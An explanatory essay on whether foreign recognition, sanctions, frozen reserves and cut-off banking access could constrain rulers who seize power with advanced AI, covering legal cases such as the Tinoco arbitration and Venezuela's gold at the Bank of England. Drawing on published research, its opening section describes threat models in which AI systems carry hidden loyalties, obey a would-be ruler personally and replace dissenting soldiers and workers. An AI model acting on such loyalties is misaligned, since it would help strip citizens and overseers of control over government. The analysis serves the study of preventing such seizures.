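# Foreign recognition, sanctions and financial access as limits on rulers who seize power with AI

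## What a ruler needs from foreign governments and banks

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by one person or a small group in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Nobody has yet carried one out. Ordinary coups are common, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* counts more than 490 since 1950, including failed ones. An illegitimate regime is a government that holds office by breaking the rules that confer it, whether by seizing power in a coup or by annulling an election it has lost. Such a regime needs cooperation from soldiers and officials at home, from foreign governments that accept it as speaking for the country, and from foreign banks and firms that will deal with it. People abroad can refuse, but it is an open question how much their refusal would limit a ruler with advanced AI.

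### The argument about loyal machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need many people at home to fight for them, run the government and produce economic output. A small force can seize a capital (60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967), but governing afterwards takes many more people, and they can stop cooperating. In an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where soldiers took power but discontent spread through so many parts of society that the country no longer functioned under them, and they handed power back to a more democratic government. He suggested that a junta with sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refused to cooperate.

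The argument assumes AI far beyond the systems of April 2025. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, public administration and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. They identify three ways such systems could help someone seize a state. A head of state might openly demand personal obedience from military and government AI. The head of an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army then buys. Or a few people might keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to out-plan everyone else. After a successful coup, strikes and civil disobedience become much less effective because AI workers can replace the strikers, and the ruler can discard even the allies who helped.

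Foreign countries appear in this account mostly as rivals, victims or overseers. Competition between armed forces pushes each to automate in a hurry, and a foreign adversary might plant secret loyalties of its own. A coup in the country that leads in AI could end in control over all the others, for example if that country stops them from developing powerful AI or outgrows them. *AI-enabled coups*, the post that announced the work on the forum LessWrong, adds that such a coup might well be the best first step for someone who wants to rule the world. Davidson and colleagues would ideally have allied nations help supervise any single national AI project. They cite the Quebec Agreement, which gave the United States, Britain and Canada a joint committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons.

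All of that concerns the time before a coup, or conquest after it. In a note about how long rule after a coup could last, Davidson and colleagues remark that outsiders could prevent coup leaders who control only one state from locking in their power for good, although treaties of non-interference might themselves become permanent. They do not explain in the note how outsiders would do this. Neither their paths to a coup nor their table of countermeasures includes recognition, central-bank reserves or access to payments.

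That is a reasonable choice for a study of how people seize power, especially one written with the United States in mind. Much of the world keeps its reserves in American dollars and pays through American banks, so an American ruler would have less to fear from foreign bankers than almost any other ruler. But Davidson and colleagues intend their argument to apply to both democracies and autocracies, and most countries are in a far weaker position. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raised the possibility that foreign AI companies might refuse to sell to countries at high risk of a coup. Davidson thought this might be quite normal for such a powerful technology, but worried that it was "just a delaying tactic", because China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell access to autocracies that wanted it.

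The size of the technological lead also matters. In the comments under the *AI-enabled coups* post, one participant argued that a country with a big lead, once its AI was good enough for a coup at home, would soon be strong enough to end the international race too, but conceded that this argument fails if the race is very close. In that case, outsiders remain independent and can still refuse to cooperate.

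### One cargo of diesel

Outsiders grant a government four things that matter here: recognition, access to its reserves, payment services and trade. A single purchase requires all four. Suppose a state fuel company buys 40,000 tonnes of diesel, roughly one tanker's load, from a trading house in Geneva at $750 a tonne. It owes the trader $30 million, payable in dollars. The company has only the national currency, so it asks its bank for dollars, and the bank asks the central bank.

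The central bank can make payments like this one from its foreign reserves, which are the foreign currency, bonds and gold it owns. Much of this wealth is usually held outside the country. A dollar deposit is an entry in the books of an institution that deals in dollars. For many central banks, that institution is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which also holds their American government bonds for them. To raise $30 million, the central bank sells some bonds and instructs the New York Fed to pay.

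New York then has to know whose instruction it is. If officers took over the central bank last week and the governor they removed is sending contrary orders from exile, both sides claim the same account. Recognition of a government, which is another state's acceptance that a particular group speaks and acts for a country, bears on who can sign for the account. It is distinct from recognising that the country is a state, which is not in doubt here. A de facto government, one that controls the country in practice whether or not others recognise it, may have the central bank's building, staff and computers and still be unable to spend the bank's money. How far recognition determines who can sign depends on the legal rules for the account.

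Say that New York accepts the signature. The dollars still have to reach Geneva. The fuel company's bank has no American branch, so it keeps a dollar account with a large American bank, its correspondent bank. A correspondent holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them across borders. The payment now runs as follows:

1. The Federal Reserve deducts $30 million from the central bank's account and adds it to the correspondent's.
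2. The correspondent adds $30 million to the account of the fuel company's bank.
3. That bank tells the correspondent to pay the trader.
4. The correspondent passes the money to the American bank that acts for the trader's Swiss bank.
5. The Swiss bank credits the trader.

No dollar has left the United States. Several institutions have changed numbers in their ledgers, and any of them could have declined to.

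The banks mostly send each other instructions over SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium owned by its member institutions. SWIFT carries messages in a standard form and lets the recipient check who sent them, but it doesn't hold money or settle payments. Losing correspondent banks is therefore probably worse for a bank than losing SWIFT. Without SWIFT, it still has its balances at its correspondents and can try to give orders another way, though more slowly and with more risk of error or fraud. Without correspondents, it can still send messages over SWIFT, but the banks that receive them will not act on them.

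Being able to pay for diesel is not enough to get it delivered. The trader has to be willing to sell it, a shipowner has to carry it and an insurer has to cover it. Many sellers also ask for a letter of credit from a bank they trust, which is the bank's promise to pay once the seller presents the shipping documents. Sanctions are limits that states place on trade, finance, travel or assets to change a target's behaviour or weaken it, and they can block the purchase at any step. A government can freeze the reserves, forbid the correspondent to serve the bank, or forbid the trader to sell. Firms sometimes refuse even without a government order. A correspondent may turn down a transfer because it would earn only a small fee and would risk a very large fine if it had misjudged the customer.

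These kinds of cooperation often go together, but a government can have some without the others. Only about a dozen states recognise the government of Taiwan, yet it trades with most of the world and has some of the largest reserves of any government. Western governments recognise Russia's government, but in 2022 they froze a large part of its central bank's reserves. Calling a regime "isolated" is therefore imprecise, and it is more useful to say which of the four kinds of cooperation it has lost and who withdrew them.

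### Goods and permissions

A ruler needs both goods and permissions from abroad. Diesel is a good, and a country that imports it could make liquid fuel from coal instead if it had enough coal, plant and electricity and accepted the cost. Chips are also goods, though much harder to make. Recognition and the right to draw on an account in New York are permissions, which domestic industry can't produce because they exist only if another party grants them.

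The argument about loyal machines does not apply directly to foreigners. A ruler mainly needs labour from a soldier or a clerk, and on the assumptions that Davidson and colleagues make, a machine can supply it. A bank transfer takes very little labour, but the ruler needs the Federal Reserve's consent, and a machine in the ruler's own capital cannot give that consent on the Federal Reserve's behalf, however capable it is.

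AI could still help a ruler to get a permission or manage without it. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to have superhuman skill in political strategy and in choosing alliances, which a ruler could use to persuade foreign ministries as well as voters. AI could also earn money to buy goodwill, and new weapons would make threats more credible. If permission were refused, AI could find ways around the refusal through front companies, barter, other currencies or theft. In 2016 hackers used Bangladesh Bank's own SWIFT connection to order the New York Fed to transfer nearly $1 billion of the bank's reserves, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines before anyone stopped the transfers. A ruler with superhuman hackers might steal more than that once. Forged transfers seem less likely to work as a lasting way to pay for fuel, because the institution that keeps the ledger can block the account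 and correct the entries when it notices.

A ruler can use gold or banknotes held at home without approval from a foreign government or bank, but only if someone is willing to accept them.

Advanced AI might also weaken foreign refusal less directly, by reducing what a country needs to import, even if no foreign official changes position. This effect may matter more. Access to dollars is only as useful as what they can buy, so if AI lets a country make its own diesel at a bearable cost, a frozen account hurts it less. At the extreme, the country could live with almost no foreign trade and would hardly need its correspondent banks. Recognition may keep some value even then, because officers and officials at home may take it as a sign that the ruler will last, but a regime with few human officers has less reason to care what they think.

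Davidson and colleagues warn that a government living off taxes on AI projects could come to resemble the governments of resource-rich countries, which answer less to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. But rulers of oil-exporting countries still depend on foreign buyers, and on the foreign banks that handle the payments. An AI-rich ruler would be in the same position if the income came from selling AI services to foreigners, but not if it came from an economy that mostly serves itself.

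The AI workforce itself depends on chips and robots, which nearly every country has to import. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, based on a projection that the largest company will have computing power equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories produce them at scale. A ruler without chip plants or robot factories would have to buy this equipment before the AI workforce could replace any other import. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, to help prevent extreme concentration of power. This would in effect maintain the dependence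 on purpose, but only until the ruler could build a supply or buy one elsewhere.

### What kinds of evidence there are

How strongly has denying illegitimate regimes recognition, reserves, payments and trade constrained them, and would advanced AI weaken that constraint? Past cases provide only indirect evidence about AI's effect, because every regime on record has had to govern through people.

Legal rules determine who can sign for an account and which court or minister decides. They establish what a foreign government can withhold, but not whether losing it would matter to the ruler. Judging that requires a theory of how foreign pressure leads to political change at home, whether because the regime runs short of something or because its supporters desert it. Setting out the steps in that process makes it possible to ask which of them an AI workforce would remove.

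Statistical studies compare many regimes and can estimate the average effect of sanctions, but governments do not choose their targets at random. Sanctions will look more effective than they are if governments mostly impose them on regimes that are already close to collapse, and less effective if governments reserve them for regimes that have resisted quieter pressure. More data does not remove this selection effect by itself. Case histories are better at showing the order of events and how rulers evaded sanctions, but there are few of them, and each regime had different neighbours, mineral deposits and foreign allies.

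Growth models bear on AI more directly. They estimate how fast an economy with automated labour might expand without foreign trade, and the results depend heavily on assumptions about how easily machines can replace workers and local materials can replace imported ones. Measurements of present dependence are more reliable because they count the fuel, chips and machinery that a country buys abroad. They may also become outdated fastest, because a ruler under pressure would use the AI to reduce the country's greatest dependencies.

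## How recognition decides who controls a state's money abroad

When a bank receives two sets of orders for one account, it must follow one or pay nobody. In the diesel purchase described earlier, that bank was the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. American law lets it rely on the Secretary of State's answer instead of judging for itself who won the coup. English judges defer to the Foreign Secretary in much the same way. Control of a country's money abroad therefore depends partly on how foreign ministries decide which group is the government, and they have never agreed on a test.

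### Control, constitution or silence

Under the traditional test of effective control, whoever runs the territory with the population going along is the government, however they took power. *Whither Democratic Legitimism* (Roth 2015) described this as still the default, and as a right of political communities "to be ruled by their own thugs". Until very recently, most governments traced their own origins to a revolution, a coup or a civil war, and the test presumes that people see foreign intervention as predatory. Roth allowed for modest exceptions, such as Haiti in 1991–94 and Sierra Leone in 1997–98, where states of very different political outlooks agreed that the population had plainly rejected the people in charge.

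The main rival test is constitutional legitimacy. Carlos Tobar, a foreign minister of Ecuador, proposed that American states refuse to recognise revolutionary governments until an election had confirmed them. Five Central American states put a version of this into a treaty in 1907 (Islam, 2022, *The Murky State Practice on Recognition of Governments*). *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status* (Pavlopoulos, 2024) argues that international law has moved in this direction since the 1990s. On this reading, an independent claimant with a valid claim under the constitution is the government for as long as the claim lasts, even if it controls no territory. A junta in full control qualifies only if there is no such claimant. Neither the claimant nor the junta has to be democratic.

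These two views lead to opposite results after many coups. If a president flees abroad while officers hold the whole country, the officers soon become the government under the control test. Under Pavlopoulos's test, the exiled president remains the government until he or she gives up the claim, which includes resigning. Coup leaders therefore have a reason to extract a letter of resignation. Pavlopoulos finds it unclear whether duress makes such a letter invalid, because leaders who arguably resigned under pressure, such as Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti in 2004, did not try to reclaim office afterwards.

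In 1930 Genaro Estrada, Mexico's foreign secretary, rejected declarations of recognition as insulting, because they imply that one government may judge another's internal affairs. Mexico would instead keep its diplomats in place or withdraw them. Many states have since adopted similar policies. Islam lists Switzerland by 1945, France and Belgium in 1965, the United States in the 1970s, Britain in 1980 and Australia in 1988. British ministers said they made the change because people kept mistaking recognition for approval.

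Roth points out that a state has to take a position whenever a legal right depends on who speaks for another state, so if ministers stay silent, judges must decide. After the 1997 coup in Sierra Leone, an English court had to decide, in a case involving Barclays Bank, which government controlled a state-owned telephone company. It chose the overthrown government of Ahmad Tejan Kabbah. The junta did not hold the whole country and had no constitutional basis, and other governments, including Britain's, favoured Kabbah.

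States also break their silence on recognition when it suits them. More than fifty recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as interim president in 2019 while Nicolás Maduro still ran the country (Hasar, 2025, *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention*). But a declaration of recognition may not give access to state money. In December 2012 President Obama recognised a Syrian opposition coalition as the legitimate representative of the Syrian people, and the State Department explained the next day that this was a political step with no bearing on property. The recognition that Libya's rebels received in 2011 did give them access to state assets in foreign banks while they were still fighting, Roth notes.

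### Gains made by force

The Stimson doctrine is also a policy of non-recognition, but it concerns what one state takes from another. In January 1932, after Japan's army had overrun Manchuria, the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by violating the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty that renounced war. The United States applied the same policy when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. It froze the three countries' assets and for half a century kept dealing with the legations and consulates they had opened before the annexation.

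Islam argues by analogy that if taking territory by force is illegitimate, taking office by force should be too. The analogy has moral appeal, but the pact binds states in their dealings with each other, so officers who depose their own president do not breach it. Roth adds that the architects of the post-1945 order wanted to stop wars between states and leave struggles for power within a state to its people. Stimson's doctrine would therefore apply to a ruler who used AI to conquer a neighbour, but not to one who used it only to seize power at home.

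### The Tinoco arbitration

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259. He brought in a new constitution and governed for two years without serious resistance. Twenty states recognised his government. The United States refused because of how he had come to power, and its wartime allies Britain, France and Italy also refused. Tinoco left for Europe in August 1919 and his regime fell the next month. The restored government annulled the regime's contracts and a large issue of its banknotes.

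Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company, and the two countries asked William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, to arbitrate. His award appears in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime had never been a government in international law, because it had broken the constitution of 1871 and leading powers had refused to recognise it. Costa Rica also argued that Britain could not claim rights that depended on the regime, because Britain too had refused to recognise it.

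Taft treated recognition as evidence of who governed a country. If other states refuse to recognise a group because it does not control the country, their refusal helps to prove that it is not the government. But the United States had refused to recognise Tinoco because of how he took power, so its refusal proved little about who was running Costa Rica. Under Tinoco, the courts had sat, the congress had legislated and nobody else had governed any part of the country. Taft also thought it a contradiction in terms to expect a revolution to obey the constitution it had overthrown. He held that Britain's earlier refusal to recognise Tinoco did not bind it, because Costa Rica's new government had not been harmed by relying on that refusal.

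Taft accepted that American and English courts must follow their own government's position on who rules a foreign state. An international arbitrator does not have to, so an arbitrator can treat a regime as a government even if a judge in London would deny it standing.

The Royal Bank of Canada still lost most of its case. It held 998,000 colones in notes that the restored government had cancelled, and Taft traced how the bank had acquired them. By July 1919 the regime was visibly collapsing and was printing money, some of it on unissued bond certificates. On 16 July the treasury deposited one million colones of this money at the bank. A day later the bank credited the government with $200,000, and on 2 August the treasury wrote two cheques for $100,000 each, one for the president's "approaching trip abroad" and the other to pay Tinoco's brother José Joaquín four years' salary and expenses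 in advance as minister to Italy.

Taft concluded that the bank knew, or must have known, that the money would support the brothers in exile. A loan to a de facto government can bind the country, but the lender has to show that the money was for the government's legitimate use, and the bank could not. The bank did receive a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained over the estate of José Joaquín, who had died in street violence that August. Taft held that Costa Rica could not disown the payment and also keep the mortgage. In return, the bank handed back the notes.

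The oil company lost for a different reason. Its concession included tax exemptions, which Tinoco's own constitution required the two chambers of the legislature to approve in a joint session, but only one chamber had approved the concession.

The award is only partly reassuring for a bank considering a loan to a new junta. The debt can outlive the regime if the money pays for ordinary public business, so refusing to recognize the regime does not by itself end its power to borrow in the country's name. The philosopher Thomas Pogge calls this power the borrowing privilege. But the lender may have to prove where the money went years later, when the regime's enemies hold the government's financial records. A careful bank would probably charge more for that risk or refuse to lend.

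### Who signs in New York

An arbitrator can settle a claim years after the event. The New York Fed has to decide what to do with an order when it arrives. Congress dealt with this in April 1941, when Germany occupied much of Europe and several governments were in exile, by adding to Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act. According to the text in the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*, the procedure after a coup would run as follows:

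1. The New York Fed holds the property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognises, or of that state's central bank. A coup does not change this, because the condition concerns the state and not its government.
2. The person whom the Secretary of State accepts as the country's accredited representative, usually its ambassador, gives the Secretary the name of someone with authority over the property.
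3. The Secretary decides whether to accept that authority and, if so, certifies it to the New York Fed.
4. The New York Fed pays on that person's order. The law conclusively presumes the payment to be lawful, and the bank owes nothing more to anyone for that property.

"Property" includes gold, currency, deposits and securities. A parallel paragraph gives the same protection to ordinary insured banks, so the procedure can apply to a government's commercial accounts as well as its reserves.

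The ambassador matters more here than coup leaders may expect. An ambassador who stays loyal to the deposed president, and whom the United States still accepts, can name the exiled governor of the central bank. The junta cannot put forward its own candidate by this route until the Secretary of State accepts a new envoy.

Section 25B protects a bank that pays the certified person, but it does not order the bank to pay. Central banks normally move money on authenticated messages without a certificate. After a coup, a bank that pays the wrong claimant might have to pay the same money again, so it is safer to wait. While the bank waits, the ruler cannot use the money and is nearly as badly off as if a rival controlled the account.

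Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the procedure on 25 January 2019, two days after the United States recognised Guaidó. At about the same time, the State Department accepted Guaidó's envoy, Carlos Vecchio, as Venezuela's chargé d'affaires, which provided the accredited representative the procedure requires. The certification gave Guaidó authority over certain Venezuelan government and central bank accounts held at the New York Fed or any other US-insured bank, according to The Jerusalem Post's *U.S. gives Guaido control over some Venezuelan assets*. A memo by the law firm Davis Polk describes a companion executive order that widened the sanctions definition of "Government of Venezuela" to cover people who had acted, or purported to act, on its behalf, including Maduro's officials.

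The amount of money this put out of Maduro's reach is unknown. Bloomberg's *U.S. Asserts Guaido's Control Over Key Venezuela Bank Accounts* reported that the State Department, the Treasury and the New York Fed all declined to give the account balances.

A separate sanctions order can block an account even when the signature for it has been certified, and creditors may try to seize the money in it. When Venezuelan oil revenue began to collect in US Treasury accounts in January 2026, President Trump signed an order that shielded the money from creditors and barred unauthorised transfers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's stated purpose was to preserve the funds for American foreign policy objectives.

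The Section 25B procedure suits a contest between two claimants but is much less useful against an incumbent. A head of state who annuls an election, or uses obedient AI systems to make elections irrelevant, already has accredited ambassadors and a central-bank governor whose signature is on file. If there is no rival for the Secretary of State to certify, the United States would have to freeze the account through sanctions, as it did to Russia's central bank in 2022.

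### The gold in London

The dispute between Maduro and Guaidó reached the English courts over gold held at the Bank of England. In 2020 the board of Venezuela's central bank under Maduro asked for the gold, and a rival board appointed by Guaidó told the Bank of England not to release it. Court documents put the gold's value at about $1.95 billion that year, according to Fox News' *World leaders criticize US capture of Nicolas Maduro*.

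The judges had to interpret the Foreign Secretary's February 2019 statement that Britain recognised Guaidó as "constitutional interim President" until Venezuela could hold credible elections. In July 2020 the High Court judge Nigel Teare found the statement unequivocal and therefore binding, because courts and ministers must take the same position on recognition. "There cannot be two presidents of Venezuela," Teare said, as quoted in DW's *UK judge denies Maduro over $1 billion in gold* (2020). The Court of Appeal disagreed, because Britain still had diplomatic relations with Maduro's government and so might have regarded Guaidó as the rightful president and Maduro as the president in fact.

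In December 2021 the Supreme Court held that Teare had been right about recognition. By recognising Guaidó as head of state, the British government had necessarily declined to recognise Maduro in that role for any purpose, and the courts had to accept that. The judges also doubted that the distinction between recognising a government in law and recognising it in fact would have much use in future.

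That settled who was president, but not fully who ran the central bank. English courts generally do not question the validity of a foreign government's acts inside its own country, so they would accept Guaidó's appointments to the board. However, Venezuela's highest court had ruled the appointments void, and English courts sometimes give effect to foreign judgments. The Supreme Court sent this point back to the High Court, which refused in July 2022 to give effect to the Venezuelan rulings. Maduro's side had lost again, according to JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold* (2022).

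Guaidó's side won the case but did not get the gold either. When American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper indicated that Britain would not recognise the new leadership in Caracas and that the gold would probably stay where it was. City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* put the holding at 31 tonnes, by then worth $4.8 billion. In September Britain moved to appoint an ambassador to Caracas (La Verdad, *Gobierno interino celebra que Reino Unido designará embajador*, 2026). But Venezuela still could not access the gold in late November, when Rojas (2026) reported in *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro* that a senior British official would visit to discuss it.

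Many other European governments had also recognised Guaidó, but Hasar thinks most of them meant it as political support, since they received Guaidó's envoys only as personal representatives. In Britain, a similar announcement blocked access to a large part of Venezuela's reserves because judges treated it as conclusive on who was president.

It is disputed whether international law permits this. Hasar argues that a state may refuse an unrecognised government diplomats, treaties or access to its courts, because it never owed them. But in Hasar's view, a foreign state has a right to access its property abroad, so withholding that access from the government in control because it is unrecognised is likely to be unlawful intervention. Hasar applies this argument to the British and American treatment of Venezuela, and to states that froze Afghanistan's assets after the Taliban took power.

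The objection holds only if effective control is the right test, as Hasar acknowledges. If Pavlopoulos is right and Guaidó's constitutional claim was valid, Britain and the United States were letting the real government manage its own money. Either way, the legal argument has had little practical effect so far. Asset denial is the use of non-recognition that hurts a ruler most, though Hasar's analysis would also make it the most questionable.

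### Organisations whose members disagree

The International Monetary Fund has no written test for choosing between rival governments. It says it is guided by its members' views, and in practice it looks for a majority by voting power, which depends mostly on the size of a country's economy. While it is unclear which government the members recognize, the country remains a member but nobody can draw on its resources at the Fund. In August 2021, the Fund issued $650 billion worth of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for dollars or other major currencies. Venezuela's share was about $5 billion and Afghanistan's more than $400 million, but neither Maduro nor the Taliban could use the money.

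The World Bank does have a written rule, Operational Policy 7.30, which dates from 2001. It defines a de facto government as one that comes into power, or remains there, by means that the constitution does not provide for, so it covers a president who overstays as well as a general who takes over. For loans already signed, the main concern is whether the new authorities can carry on the project and meet the country's obligations. Before making a new loan, the Bank weighs:

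- the legal and political risks to itself;
- whether the government is in effective control and has reasonable stability and public acceptance;
- whether it accepts the country's past international obligations;
- how many countries, especially neighbours, recognise it or deal with it;
- what other international organisations are doing.

Under the policy, dealing with a government does not mean approving of it. A ruler who keeps order and services the debt could meet much of this test without holding an election, but the criteria of public acceptance and neighbouring countries' attitudes still give the Bank wide discretion to refuse.

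At the United Nations, rival governments compete for their country's seat. Each delegation needs credentials signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A nine-member committee examines them, and the General Assembly has the final say. A 1950 resolution tells the Assembly to consider the purposes of the UN Charter and the circumstances of each case when deciding between rival claims. This leaves the Assembly wide discretion, and the committee often postpones a decision, which favours whoever already has the seat. In 2021, postponement left the ambassadors of the overthrown governments of Myanmar and Afghanistan in place. The seat brings no money with it, but other organisations look to the Assembly when choosing which government to deal with.

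### What continues without recognition

Most commerce does not require recognition of a government. No rule of recognition forbids the Geneva trader from selling diesel to an unrecognised regime's fuel company. A government that wants to stop the sale must impose sanctions, which is a separate decision from recognition. In February 1917 the United States warned its citizens that it would not support any claims arising from business with Tinoco, but the warning did not prohibit the business.

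Lord Denning, an English judge, said in a 1978 case that courts could give effect to the laws of an unrecognised body in effective control, at least on everyday matters such as marriages, divorces and leases. Islam notes an older English decision to the contrary. An unrecognised regime has more trouble suing, because a state that does not recognise it can close its courts to it. Its contracts may then depend more on the other side wanting repeat business, or on payment in advance.

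Working diplomatic contact also continues without recognition. Hasar reports that some states that explicitly refuse to recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government have signed agreements with it and established formal diplomatic relations. Several Latin American states accepted Guaidó's envoys as Venezuela's representatives without expelling Maduro's or handing over the embassies. Losing recognition mainly deprives a ruler of what belongs to the state but is held by others: reserves, embassy buildings and the right to draw on international lenders. It therefore does little harm of this kind to a regime with little money abroad.

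These rules do not show whether a ruler who loses recognition or access to state money abroad will fall. Taft remarked that non-recognition may have helped Tinoco's opponents into power, but he did not have to settle that question to decide the case. Tinoco lasted about thirty months without American, British or French recognition, and by the end his regime was also short of credit and facing an invasion from the north and riots in the capital. Maduro could not use the gold in London from 2020 onwards, but he was still president when American forces arrived in 2026.

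## How pressure from abroad could remove a ruler, and what AI would change in the theory

Foreign pressure, such as blocking access to a bank account in New York, endangers a ruler only if it causes problems at home, which it can do in two ways. The first is loss of inputs, in which the regime is denied goods, money or technology it needs, so that tanks run out of fuel or power stations run out of spare parts. The second is loss of supporters, in which officers, officials, business owners or citizens abandon the regime, even if it still has everything it needs to function. The two overlap, since a regime that runs out of money can't pay its officers, but they rest on different assumptions.

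Cutting off inputs works only if they are hard to replace. If a fuel company can buy diesel through a neighbouring country at 20 per cent above the market price, the embargo only makes fuel more expensive. The shortage also has to affect something the ruler cares about, but most rulers can decide who goes short, so hospitals will probably run out of diesel before the presidential guard does.

Foreign pressure can remove a ruler by turning his supporters against him only if he needs people who would be better off after a change of government and can help bring it about. A general who expects any successor to put him on trial won't defect to escape a travel ban. Even generals who all want the ruler gone may wait for one another, because the first to act may end up acting alone.

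### Paying for loyalty with less money

An example with invented numbers shows why a smaller budget is dangerous. Suppose a regime collects 100 units of revenue. If its officers rebelled, they would have a 40 per cent chance of overthrowing it, and the fight would cost each side 10. Rebelling would therefore be worth 30 to the officers on average (40 per cent of 100, less 10). A ruler who pays them 30 is safe and keeps 70, whereas fighting them would be worth only 50 (60 per cent of 100, less 10).

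Now foreign governments impose sanctions and promise to lift them if this ruler goes. The officers still want 30, because the sanctions would end if they took power. If the sanctions take away 75 units, the ruler has 25 left and can't pay them. If the sanctions take 60, the ruler could pay but would keep only 10, whereas fighting is worth 14 (60 per cent of 40, less 10). A calculating ruler would then attack the officers, so repression can begin well before the ruler becomes unable to pay.

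A lot depends on the promise to lift the sanctions. If the sanctions would stay in place under the officers too, a loss of 75 units leaves a successful rebel with 25. Rebelling is then worth 40 per cent of 25, minus 10, which is zero, so the ruler doesn't need to pay the officers anything.

A ruler can also shift the loss from sanctions onto others. *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis, 2019) models a state that can move wealth between groups at home. If the state can do this cheaply, it responds to sanctions on a favoured group by giving that group more, for instance by taxing everyone else. Davis concludes that targeted sanctions are suited to use against states with little capacity to redistribute.

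Oechslin (2013) argues in *Targeting Autocrats* that making the population poorer may protect a regime. In Oechslin's model, a revolt temporarily paralyses public services and everyone loses income. Poor people can least afford this loss, so the regime cuts public services in advance to make people poorer and discourage them from rebelling. One example is Iraq after 1990, where Saddam Hussein's government imposed its own embargo on about 3.1 million people in the north, on top of the United Nations embargo on the whole country. In August 1991 the Security Council authorised oil sales to pay for humanitarian imports, but the government did not use the offer until 1996. War damage and a wish to turn foreign opinion against the sanctions could also explain some of this. The strategy hurts the ruler too, because a poorer economy leaves less to take. In the model, the elite is mostly trying to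 hold on to power until it finds a safe place of exile.

Rulers can instead try to appease the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that whether a ruler appeases potential revolutionaries or suppresses the freedoms they need to organise depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A government that taxes its citizens' work loses income if it shuts down their phones and keeps them off the streets, while one funded by oil exports loses much less.

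The ruler's easiest response is to blame foreigners for the shortages. If citizens see the shortages as an attack on their country, they may rally behind the ruler and regard opposition leaders who called for sanctions as collaborators. *Optimal Compellence*, a theoretical study of coercion, compares measures that hurt the whole population with measures aimed at the political elite, and examines whether each kind unites the population and the elite or divides them.

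### What a coup pays

Foreign money also affects whether anyone attempts a coup. In *Achieving Democracy* (2001), Pogge argues that two international conventions reward people who seize power. The borrowing privilege lets a ruler take on debt in the country's name, and the resource privilege entitles whoever holds power to sell the country's natural resources and give the buyer valid ownership. Pogge contrasts this with ordinary theft. A company that buys oil from a junta owns it, and foreign courts will protect its title, whereas someone who buys stolen goods from a burglar doesn't own them. Finnin's *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis* describes how strongmen might seize a weak state to get these privileges and enrich themselves. Pogge's *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (2006) discusses similar privileges over treaties and arms.

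Pogge cites Leonard Wantchekon's finding that a one per cent increase in dependence on primary exports raises the probability of authoritarian rule by nearly 8 per cent. That fits the argument, although dictators may also neglect other industries, which would produce the same pattern.

Pogge suggests that new democracies amend their constitutions to bar any future unconstitutional government from borrowing in the country's name or selling its public property. Anyone who lent to such a government or bought from it would risk losing their money when democracy returned. Somebody has to decide which governments are unconstitutional, and Pogge notes that foreign governments may not want to call new rulers unconstitutional if they like them or helped to install them. Rich countries might also resist the plan because their banks profit from the loans and their firms from cheap resources. Pogge therefore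 thinks the plan would work better if many developing countries adopted it together.

### Loans that successors need not repay

Jayachandran and Kremer, in *Odious Debt* (2006), propose a way to stop banks from lending to dictators. Governments usually repay what a fallen dictator borrowed, because a country that defaults may find it hard to borrow again and creditors can seize its assets abroad. After the Sandinistas overthrew Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua in 1979, their leader Daniel Ortega told the United Nations that they would repudiate Somoza's debts. They reconsidered when Cuban allies warned that this would alienate Western capitalist countries.

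Under the proposal, the Security Council or a group of large countries would declare that new loans to a particular regime do not bind its successors. They would also change their laws so that creditors could not seize a successor's assets over those loans. The successor would then have little reason to repay, and banks that foresaw this would not lend. Jayachandran and Kremer argue that such a sanction enforces itself, because a bank that breaks it probably loses its money, whereas a firm that breaks a trade embargo makes a profit. They think it could have worked against Franjo Tudjman's government in Croatia. The major powers cut off its loans from the International Monetary Fund in 1997, but commercial banks lent it another $2 billion before Tudjman died in 1999.

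The main objection is that a body that can cancel debts might cancel too many. If it cared more about a poor country than about the country's creditors, it could call an honest loan odious after the government had spent the money. Banks that feared this would stop lending to legitimate governments too. Jayachandran and Kremer reply that the body should rule only on future loans. It couldn't take money from existing lenders, so it would have little to gain from condemning a decent government. It might still do so for political reasons, so they suggest requiring a supermajority.

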